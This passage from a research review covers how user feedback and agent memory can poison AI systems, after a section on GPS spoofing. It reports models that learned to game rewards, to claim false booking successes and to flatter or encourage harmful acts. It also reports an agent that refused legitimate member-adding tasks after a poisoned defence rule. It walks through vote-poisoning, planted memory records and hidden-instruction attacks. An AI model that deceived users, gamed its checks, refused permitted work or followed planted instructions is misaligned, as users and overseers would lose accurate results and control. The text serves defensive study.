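and the usual chi-square test accepts a satellite position if the square of the innovation divided by P + R stays below a threshold. With P = 0.1, R = 0.9 and a threshold of 9, this gives the values used above, K = 0.1 and g = 3 metres. If the typical error of the prediction triples, P rises to 0.9. The filter now corrects itself by half the innovation and accepts innovations of up to 4 metres, so a single false position can move it by 2 metres instead of 30 centimetres. Uncertainty makes the filter both more tolerant and more responsive, which is sensible when the satellites are genuine and dangerous when they are not.

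Such periods do occur. Wang, Li and colleagues found that drones are more vulnerable to false positions while manoeuvring than in steady, straight flight. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines the same question for cars that are cruising at high speed, pulling away from a standstill or accelerating out of a turn.

### When the honest sensor becomes the outlier

Adding another position sensor should help. Many self-driving systems also use lidar, which measures the surroundings with laser pulses, and locate themselves by comparing these measurements with a map. If the lidar readings aren't spoofed, they pull the estimate back towards the true position, much as genuine data pull back the centre of the detector.

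We can extend the simple filter to include this. At each step the satellite receiver adds at most Kg to the error, and lidar removes a fraction L of the error that is already there. The two effects balance when

e = Kg/L.

With K = 0.1, g = 3 metres and L = 0.2, the attacker can't push the estimate more than 1.5 metres off. But suppose the filter also rejects lidar readings more than 3 metres from its prediction, and for a few seconds it gives lidar less weight, so that L drops to 0.05. The limit on the error rises to 6 metres, and the error passes 3 metres after eight more reports. The filter then rejects accurate lidar readings because they are too far from its corrupted prediction. Even if L returns to 0.2 a moment later, the filter keeps rejecting them, and the error grows by 30 centimetres with each report, without limit.

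This is a toy calculation, but researchers found a comparable weakness in software for real vehicles. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) describe *Drift with Devil* as the first security study of positioning by several combined sensors in highly automated driving. Their project page, *FusionRipper*, reports that combining sensors generally improves security. *SSD* likewise cites their finding that a constant false offset has much less effect on a system that combines satellites, motion sensors and lidar. But the combination also had what they call a take-over vulnerability, which appears only at certain, unpredictable moments. Their attack, also named FusionRipper, waits for one.

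The extended version of *Drift with Devil* (2020) reports that, on recordings of real drives, FusionRipper achieved success rates of over 97 per cent at making a car leave the road and over 91 per cent at putting it in the wrong lane of traffic. Those figures depend on well-chosen settings. When the attacker had to find the settings in advance, which took up to half a day, the average success rate was still over 80 per cent. The researchers told 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles about the problem. According to Synced (2021), 17 had begun to investigate it and one was working on a fix.

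These experiments are now six years old, and they used recorded drives, which leaves out some of the difficulty of spoofing a moving car over the air. Still, they show that several sensors don't provide independent evidence if the system uses a single corrupted estimate to choose which of them to trust. The most promising remedy Shen, Won and colleagues found was to use a camera to check whether the car was still in its lane. Lane markings don't depend on the position estimate, and the car can make an emergency stop if the camera shows it drifting out of its lane.

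### The limits of the innovation test

Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, distinguish four patterns of false positions: a single wild reading, a series of noisier readings, a constant shift, and a gradual drift. An innovation test works well against a single wild reading, and it catches a constant shift at the start if the shift is large enough. A gradual drift is the hardest of the four for it to detect.

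Operators can't solve this just by tightening the test, because ordinary sensor noise causes false alarms even at normal settings. A deeper problem is that a slow drift also corrupts the prediction. Wang, Hong and Ban point out that a small gap between the prediction and the satellite position then no longer indicates that either is right. Other tests add up these small gaps over time, which makes a persistent drift easier to notice, but they still measure the gaps from the same prediction.

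Their own solution uses roadside transmitters as an independent reference. A car within range calculates its position from a transmitter's signal. Between transmitters, it estimates its position from the last one it calculated, using only a model of its own motion. This second estimate doesn't use the satellite signal, so a spoofer can't gradually shift it. In simulations and on real driving data, the method was effective against several kinds of spoofing, including FusionRipper. It assumes that the roadside signals are secure and that there are enough transmitters. The reference also becomes less certain as the car travels farther from the last transmitter.

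If a car only switches off its satellite receiver after an alarm, the error that has already built up stays in its position estimate and carries into its next predictions. Wang, Hong and Ban therefore also reset the estimate using the roadside positions. A poisoned face template likewise stays poisoned after the attacker stops sending images.

### Phones in 2026

Spoofing a phone has often required no gradual approach. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on phones and reports that many independent tests broadly agree. Phones remain susceptible to spoofing and do little to reject a new position, even when it departs abruptly from their earlier positions or from other data they hold. At a conference in Portland in 2017, someone failed to shut down a satellite simulator properly, and numerous phones within about ten metres adopted the wrong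 date or time.

Some phones seem to reject what looks unfamiliar. In one study, researchers sent three phones false satellite signals that placed them 144 kilometres from their true location. The phones tracked the false signals but often left them out of the position calculation, and either kept the right position or lost the satellite position altogether. When the same team tested 18 phones with a false location only 12 kilometres away, and interrupted the genuine signals first, the phones reported the false location much more often. This fits the idea that phones accept a false location more readily when it is closer to the true one, but it doesn't prove it, because the team also changed the phones and the treatment of the genuine signals.

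Many newer phones receive satellite signals on two frequencies, and a simple spoofer imitates only one. In principle, the other frequency could expose the false signal and supply the true position. But researchers found that many dual-frequency chips still gave false positions during real spoofing events. They suggest that these chips use the older frequency to find the newer one, so an error in the first carries over to the second. A chip that the researchers designed to search the two frequencies separately was not spoofed in the same events. It would offer less protection against a spoofer who imitated both.

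Phones also contain motion sensors, which a false satellite signal doesn't affect. In the most thorough study of this approach in Argo and colleagues' survey, an innovation test on three phones reliably detected strong spoofing. However, the innovations also grew when genuine signals were weak or reflected off buildings, and their normal range differed between phones. A threshold loose enough to avoid constant false alarms in a city centre would allow more slow drift, but the results the survey reports for this method don't establish how much.

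The survey ranks defences by whether they can detect spoofing, identify which signals are false, or restore a position the user can trust. Most of the methods for phones only detect spoofing. Two kinds can also identify false signals under favourable conditions, and none restores a trusted position. Most of this research was done on Android, which has no built-in check that satellite signals are genuine. Android lets apps read some of the receiver's measurements, so an app can warn its user about a false position, but the app may be unable to stop the phone's location service from reporting that position to every other app.

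## Can users' votes and queries retrain a language model for everyone?

A language model usually runs on a single set of parameters for all its users, so an update based on one person's feedback can change the answers everyone else gets. By contrast, a poisoned face template opens one phone, and a spoofed position misleads one vehicle. Some companies still train language models on user feedback because it costs them almost nothing and they receive enormous amounts of it.

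### From a vote to an update

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer stores each comparison as a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give every answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

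If one answer scores two points higher than another, for example, it has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is now the acceptance rule, and it applies any false preference it has learned to prompts that nobody voted on.

Newer methods don't use the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. But users rarely compare two answers, and instead click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the one they got. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from these ratings, making approved answers more probable and disapproved ones less so.

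### Products that learn from their users

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the ratings as one of several reward signals, which also cover correctness and safety. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and tested each one before release.

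Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates much faster. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

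0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when p is above a quarter. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Acceptance doesn't prove that the code is right, of course, since a programmer may accept a line with a flaw in it.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it on a set of tests. They found a fault in the acceptance rule, which discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded failure was not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures.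 In another case, Composer asked questions to avoid making risky edits, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people who need working code will object to a model that only looks successful. That is plausible when the code fails at once, but less so when a flaw surfaces months later.

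Neither company's description covers how it screens hostile or coordinated votes, or whether it limits a single account's influence. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many ratings it uses or how heavily it weights them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well an attack that works in a laboratory would work on these products. The products also may not be typical, since the Tab team wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data.

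### From planted answers to planted votes

The first attacks on preference data assumed a fairly powerful attacker. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes both the answers and the preferences and slips them into public datasets that developers download. The attacker wants a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. Poisoned pairs made up 1 per cent of one dataset and 4.6 per cent of the other.

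On the second dataset, an unpoisoned reward model preferred the planted answers to the best original ones 22 per cent of the time, and a poisoned one did so 88 per cent of the time. On the first, the planted answers already had an advantage before poisoning, and the figure rose from 65 to 90 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 per cent in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

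The next stage amplified the effect. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on the chosen answers. If 2 per cent of a model's answers contained the planted opinion, the chance that at least one of 32 contained it would be 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent. A reward model that always ranked such answers first would therefore put the opinion in nearly half of the new training examples. The real reward models were less consistent, but one round still doubled the frequency of the planted opinion in most experiments. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the poisoned pairs hard to detect because they closely resembled genuine ones. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data reduced the effect.

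Later studies mostly confirmed that small amounts of false preference data matter. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the preference labels, choosing those most relevant to safety, and produced reward models that judged safety badly but ordinary conversation about as well as before. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a benchmark, PoisonBench, in which the effect of poisoning had a log-linear relation to the share of poisoned data across a wide range of models. Longer training doesn't necessarily remove the effect. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8 per cent of the preference data for a model that handles images and text, and the effect persisted through five passes over the data.

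Unlike these attackers, who could all edit a dataset, an ordinary chatbot user can only write queries and vote on the model's answers.

### What one user could do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker with an ordinary account and no access to the provider's systems can change a model for everyone by voting on its answers. The attacker gets the model to give a false answer some of the time, upvotes it whenever it appears, and downvotes the correct alternative. The provider then trains on these votes along with everyone else's. The attack works best when the model gives the false answer only some of the time, because an answer it never gives can't receive a vote and one it always gives leaves little to reinforce. In a check of how often models gave the false answer, three did so in 43, 47 and 68 per cent of attempts. One was GPT-5, which Hillel and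 colleagues used only for this check.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, mainly with KTO, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B. In the standard set-up, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The researchers tried to make the models treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a security check on internet connections.

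| Implanted content | False option chosen before | False option chosen after | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | None with up to 2,000 hostile examples |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | None with up to 2,000 hostile examples |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The middle columns show how often the model picked the false option when it had to choose between two. The effect carried over from the attacker's artificial conversations to plain questions, which matters most because other users would never type what the attacker typed. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed.

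The last column limits the claim considerably, because the model went back to what it had said before training when asked an open question about the invented animal. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers to open questions 16 per cent of the time. When the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, as an attacker with access to the data could, the figure was 93 per cent. Ordinary votes are evidently a much weaker way to plant new facts than writing the training examples directly. They worked far better on the code, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than introducing a new idea. The insecure code is also more worrying than the invented animal, since it appeared when someone simply asked for a program.

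The experiments on financial news don't settle how many votes an attacker would need against a large provider. The number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. Even with 10,000 ordinary examples to 100 hostile ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues reason that the hostile votes all push the model in one direction, whereas ordinary votes mostly concern other things and don't counteract them. If that held at any scale, a few hundred hostile votes would be enough against a provider that collects millions. But 1 per cent is the lowest hostile share they report, and a provider that collects ten million ratings would dilute the same 100 votes a thousand times further.

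The set-up also favours the attacker by assuming that the provider trains on unfiltered conversations, accepts hundreds of similar votes from one person, and uses no competing reward signal that would penalise a false statement. OpenAI, by contrast, combines several signals. The results also depend on the training method. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable, but report only 11 per cent for the forced choice and 5 per cent for open questions. The experiment shows that votes alone can change what a small model tells other users, but not whether anyone could do this to a commercial product.

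When a model learns from its own majority answers, an attacker can do harm by supplying questions, without voting on the answers. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found that training on an attacker's questions can strengthen harmful behaviour the model already shows, and that it weakens the model's reasoning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

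The best-known failure of this kind in a real product involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

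The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial in isolation. To see how this can happen, suppose in an invented example that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid answer wins as long as w is below one third. A developer could raise w from 0.1 to 0.3 and the candid answer would still win, but a further increase to 0.35 would make the flattering answer win.

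OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The users liked it, and the company released it. However, the trial wasn't an independent check, because it relied on largely the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would score well on both.

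We don't know how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. Researchers also disagree about the general link between RLHF and sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer under pressure from a user, mixes up how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Training after the initial stage mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer. The criticism is fair, but the complaints about GPT-4o went well beyond changed answers.

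OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good.

### Models that learn whom to please

Sycophancy is a fairly mild result of training for approval. Kumar and colleagues' imaginary assistant went further and changed the person who gave the feedback, by getting its user addicted to games. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn something similar in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

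In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the assistant could see. Simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated the assistant highly for encouraging them, and it learned to encourage them. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

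These results assume that every user rewards bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting susceptible and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while it advised everyone else properly. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, but the effect remained when the researchers removed the hint. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble conversations with those users.

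Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one deception with another. The assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Even when the filter recognised the worst conversations, training on the borderline ones that passed could still produce harmful behaviour. Adding conventional safety examples, even until they made up three quarters of the training data, reduced the harm very little but improved scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

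Model-based filters can also throw away good feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without the objections that users had raised in real conversations. Including the objection raised the share of problems resolved from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a smaller one. A strong model was then asked to choose between the two revisions in cases where only the one based on feedback had solved the problem. It chose correctly in 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller one's. These figures are rather uncertain, because human checks agreed poorly with the automatic verdicts on whether a real problem had been solved. Results on artificial errors, where the checks agreed well, pointed the same way but were less extreme.

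About half of the objections in those conversations expressed a personal wish, such as for a vegan version of a recipe. Applying such wishes to every user would be a mistake, even though the feedback is honest. Some approval is also unsuitable for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised the model for an answer that broke its safety rules.

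### A minority that shifts the standard for everyone

Unlike the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the one in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) couldn't tell its users apart. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they showed it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

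The original model told 34 per cent of the people at fault that they had done nothing wrong. This share rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and stayed about the same when there were none. The model could still distinguish the two groups of authors as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Among people at fault, the rise was 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13 points for those who made no request.

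When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it behaved much as in the earlier study. It sided with users who sought validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

A simple calculation shows why hidden wishes can spread one group's preference to everybody. Let s be the share of users who want validation, g the extra reward they give for it, and h the reward that other users withhold when they get it. A model that can't distinguish the groups gains from validating everyone if

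sg > (1 − s)h.

If g is 0.5 and h is only 0.1, because most people don't much mind undeserved agreement, then one user in six is enough. In the experiments the shift was gradual, without a sharp threshold, but it probably also happened because the majority's objections were too weak to offset the minority's enthusiasm.

Both studies used simulated users and small models, so neither measures what happens with real people. As partial evidence that people are vulnerable too, Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When people at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models sided with them more often than the models they were trained from did, in one case 64 per cent of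 the time instead of 30. The teams had changed more than the feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The validation-seekers were already part of the training environment that Zhang and colleagues used, making up 24.6 per cent of the simulated users in its standard version.

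## What happens when an agent reuses planted records of past success?

Unlike a model that a provider retrains on users' votes, an agent with an experience memory can drift through changes to its store of past tasks alone. A typical agent works like this:

1. It finishes a task, such as preparing a monthly sales report from a spreadsheet.
2. It summarises what worked, or keeps the whole sequence of actions.
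3. If the result counts as a success, it adds the task and the solution to its store.
4. When a new task arrives, it searches the store for the most similar earlier tasks.
5. It reads the solutions it finds as worked examples and imitates them.

Suppose the agent forgets to remove duplicate orders from the March report and nobody complains, so the report is recorded as a success. In April the agent finds the March record, leaves duplicates in again, and stores a second record of the same mistake, so in May it finds both records.

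### How closely agents copy

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this process in three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks in network data. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They call this experience-following and also found it with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Experience-following helps when the stored solution is right, but when the solution is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and sometimes makes it worse. If the agent's output is then stored, the mistake carries over to later tasks.

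The acceptance rule therefore matters a great deal. For each agent, Xiong and colleagues started from the same 100 or 180 records and varied which new ones it kept:

| New records the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

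The percentages are shares of tasks solved. Storing everything led to fewer solved tasks than learning nothing, though the difference was very small for the network agent. The last row stands in for a careful human reviewer, which few operators could afford for every task.

For the driving agent, 981 new records passed the language model's check and 998 passed the comparison with true answers. The stores were almost the same size, so the gap between 37 and 51 per cent must come from which records they contained. On hospital records, even a poor check helped, and accuracy nearly doubled. The agent stored about 1,780 new records but solved only about 750 tasks, so well over half of the records the language model approved were probably wrong.

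A small calculation shows how copying makes errors pile up. Suppose an agent imitates a randomly chosen record 90 per cent of the time. A copy of a wrong record is always wrong, and a copy of a right one goes wrong 5 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases the agent works from scratch and errs 20 per cent of the time. If a share w of the stored records is wrong, the next result is wrong with probability

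0.9[w + 0.05(1 − w)] + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065 + 0.855w.

If the agent stores everything, w settles at about 45 per cent, where it equals this probability. The agent then errs more than twice as often as it would with no memory. With a perfect check, w stays at zero and the error rate is 6.5 per cent. A check that passes 90 per cent of right results and half of the wrong ones gives an error rate of about 13 per cent.

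### False records of success

An attacker can plant false records of success without waiting for the agent to make a mistake. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, did this to DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a file that looks like ordinary project documentation. When the agent reads the file and runs the code in it, it writes the records into its own store. The false records present unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step, as methods that had worked and were safe. No acceptance rule is applied to them, because they are already labeled as successes.

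Of the 110 records in the store, 10 were false. Srivastava and He gave the agent 12 ordinary requests, for which it retrieved 48 records in total. Of these, 23 (47.9 per cent) were false, whereas random retrieval would have produced about 9 per cent. The attacker had worded the false records to resemble common requests. The agent also combined two searches, one for shared words and one for similar meaning, so a record had to rank highly in only one of them.

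This result measures only what the agent retrieved. Experience-following makes it likely, but not certain, that the agent would imitate those records. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, later ran the attack on an agent solving school mathematics problems and measured its behaviour, finding that the attack succeeded on 52.6 per cent of the problems. Srivastava and He's set-up favoured the attacker, who had supplied the 100 harmless records as well as the 10 false ones. The false records would face more competition in a store full of genuine work. The attack also depends on the agent running code from documents it reads.

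### Experiences that pass inspection

Wang and colleagues wanted an attack that would go undetected if someone inspected the records. Their attacker is an ordinary user who describes ten cases to the agent. Each case is meant to include a solution that is correct in unusual circumstances but unsuitable for most tasks, and a warning that any other approach would be disastrous. The agent reflects on these cases and writes itself a general rule. In one example, the cases described trips that ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather. The agent concluded that it must check the forecast before every booking, and did so even for an indoor business meeting.

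One experiment used an agent with memory built on LangChain, a common toolkit, and running on GPT-4o. The tasks were 350 mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that required software tools. The agent applied the faulty rule to a later task in 59 per cent of cases in mathematics, 52 per cent in medicine and 72 per cent in the tool tasks. Its accuracy fell from 92.9 to 38.6 per cent in mathematics and from 85.7 to 44.9 per cent in medicine. The main damage in the tool tasks was a rise in the average number of steps from 1.16 to 2.83. Accuracy also fell with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in OpenClaw, another agent framework. It dropped from 98.9 to 28.6 per cent in mathematics, but only from 93.1 to 69.4 per cent in medicine.

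The correct solutions had little of this effect by themselves. Without the warnings, the attack's success rate in mathematics fell from 59 per cent to 14.6 per cent, so the agent was mostly reacting to the threatened consequences. Some of the printed examples don't fit the description. In one medical case, the solution gives the wrong diagnosis and the warning corrects it. The attack was weak when the agent reflected on a few hostile cases among many ordinary ones, and strongest when it saw only hostile ones. The rule can harm other people only if the agent keeps one memory for all its users.

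A set of experiences can do harm even when each one is harmless. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted experiences that weaken an agent's refusals only in combination. They attacked two frameworks that learn from experience, ReasoningBank and SE-Agent, each running on GPT-5-mini and on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The number of planted experiences varied from case to case. The attacker then started a new session and made a harmful request from one of two standard collections, which contain 100 and 400 requests. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged that the agent had fully complied.

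The attack succeeded 86.1 per cent of the time on average, 24 percentage points more than the next best method. With Llama and the smaller collection, it succeeded 87 to 91 per cent of the time with the planted experiences and 26 to 31 per cent without them. When Yan and colleagues kept only a small part of the planted set, success remained limited, and it rose fastest as the set neared completion. The attack does not seem to have depended on any single record, so a reviewer who reads records one at a time may find nothing to remove. The attacker could read what the agent had stored after each conversation, which users of commercial products may not be able to do.

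### A defence that learns too broad a rule

In the next case, the record comes from a real attack that the system judges correctly. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) protects an agent by learning from attacks. A language model judges each completed task. If it finds harm, it writes a security rule, which SED retrieves for similar tasks later. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed how an attacker can exploit this in a simulated version of the messaging service Slack.

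The attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent reads, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeys, and SED rightly classes the episode as harmful. But SED often wrote a rule against adding members at all, when it should have written one against following such instructions from untrusted text. The agent then refused its own user's requests to add members.

Noor and Jiang ran the experiment ten times with an agent based on Nemotron, an open model, and gave it five legitimate membership and invitation tasks each time. Without the planted episode, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After a single planted episode, it completed 18. In a repeat of the experiment it completed 26 of 50, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every run in both experiments included at least one refusal. The planted episode did not affect unrelated tasks. The original attack failed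 in all 60 later attempts, so an operator who tested only security would conclude that the defence had improved.

The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction at least once. Three current models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, did not, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Even without an attacker, the judge sometimes classed legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful, and these mistakes can produce the same kind of rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

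More direct attacks on SED failed. For instance, forged reports of harm never misled the judge in ten attempts, because it assessed the agent's actions, not the claims in the retrieved text. DataInterpreter lacked this protection and accepted records that came already marked as successful.

### How often one insertion lasts

Memory systems differ widely in what they keep and return. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them by planting one instruction in a tool's output during the first task of a sequence and following it through the rest. The study used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna. Because the planted text was not a false record of success, the test measures how well planted material survives more than how readily an agent imitates a supposed success.

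| Memory system | Stored at the start | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Sequences affected at least once | Same, with a tailored instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

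Four of the systems stored the instruction nearly every time, so most of the differences arose after storage. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, and Memora can follow links back to the original episode, which brings the instruction back with everything else. Graphiti also keeps the episode but returns short facts about how things are related, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the instruction. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything and lost the instruction in about two out of five runs. When the instruction was retrieved, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

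For the last column, Yang and colleagues had another language model refine the instruction for each memory system. Letta retrieved the refined version only slightly more often than the original, but when it did, the agent acted on the instruction in 64 per cent of tasks, up from 24 per cent. A defence that performs well against a crude insertion may therefore do much worse against one tailored to the memory system.

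When the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several applications, the agent carried out the instruction in only 1.5 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks with four of the systems, and never with Letta. An instruction planted halfway through a sequence generally had less effect than one planted at the start, much as late false successes do in Pólya's urn. But even a low rate per task can affect many users over time. With Memora and the long history, the agent carried out the instruction at least once in 45 per cent of sequences.

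The instruction also spread, because the memory system often wrote it into new records after the agent had read or obeyed it. With A-MEM, 40 per cent of the tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these later copies, and the figure was 63 per cent for the tailored version. Several matching records can make an instruction look like established practice, even though they all come from one insertion.

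### Which defences help

The obvious remedy for records planted from outside is to track where each record came from. Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign a record once its environment has confirmed that the task succeeded, and discard unsigned records when it retrieves them. They did not test this, but it should stop their attack, because the attacker can't produce a valid signature. It would do little against the other three attacks, in which the agent draws the lesson from real tasks or conversations. An operator would also lose useful records written by people or other agents, unless someone signed those too.

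Several groups have tested checks that screen records before they enter an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues tried two such checks against attacks on the mathematics agent. A filter that looks for openly malicious user messages hardly affected MemoryGraft or their own attack. A language model that audits both messages and records for harm, errors and faulty logic cut MemoryGraft's success rate from 52.6 to 5.4 per cent, but that of their own attack only from 59.1 to 40.3 per cent. The auditor checks whether a record is true and safe, but a record can be both and still be a bad guide to other tasks. Yan and colleagues' attack poses a further problem, because the attacker selects experiences that look harmless when an auditor examines them separately.

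A better check tests how far the lesson applies. When Wang and colleagues made the agent search for a wider range of cases before it wrote a rule, the attack's success rate in mathematics fell from 59.1 to 37.4 per cent. When several agents debated each rule first, it fell to 28.9 per cent. Both methods also helped in medicine and tool use, but they require extra work for every lesson the agent stores.

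Noor and Jiang tried two checks of this kind on SED. One shows the system a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack, an idea they take from an earlier defence called Membrane. The other generates eight legitimate requests, tests whether the new rule would block them, and has the rule rewritten up to twice if it is too broad. The table gives the share of legitimate tasks completed:

| | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
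|---|---|---|
| After the planted episode | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate counterexample | 82% | 72% |
| With automatic tests of the rule | 88% | 60% |
| Without the planted episode | 100% | 100% |

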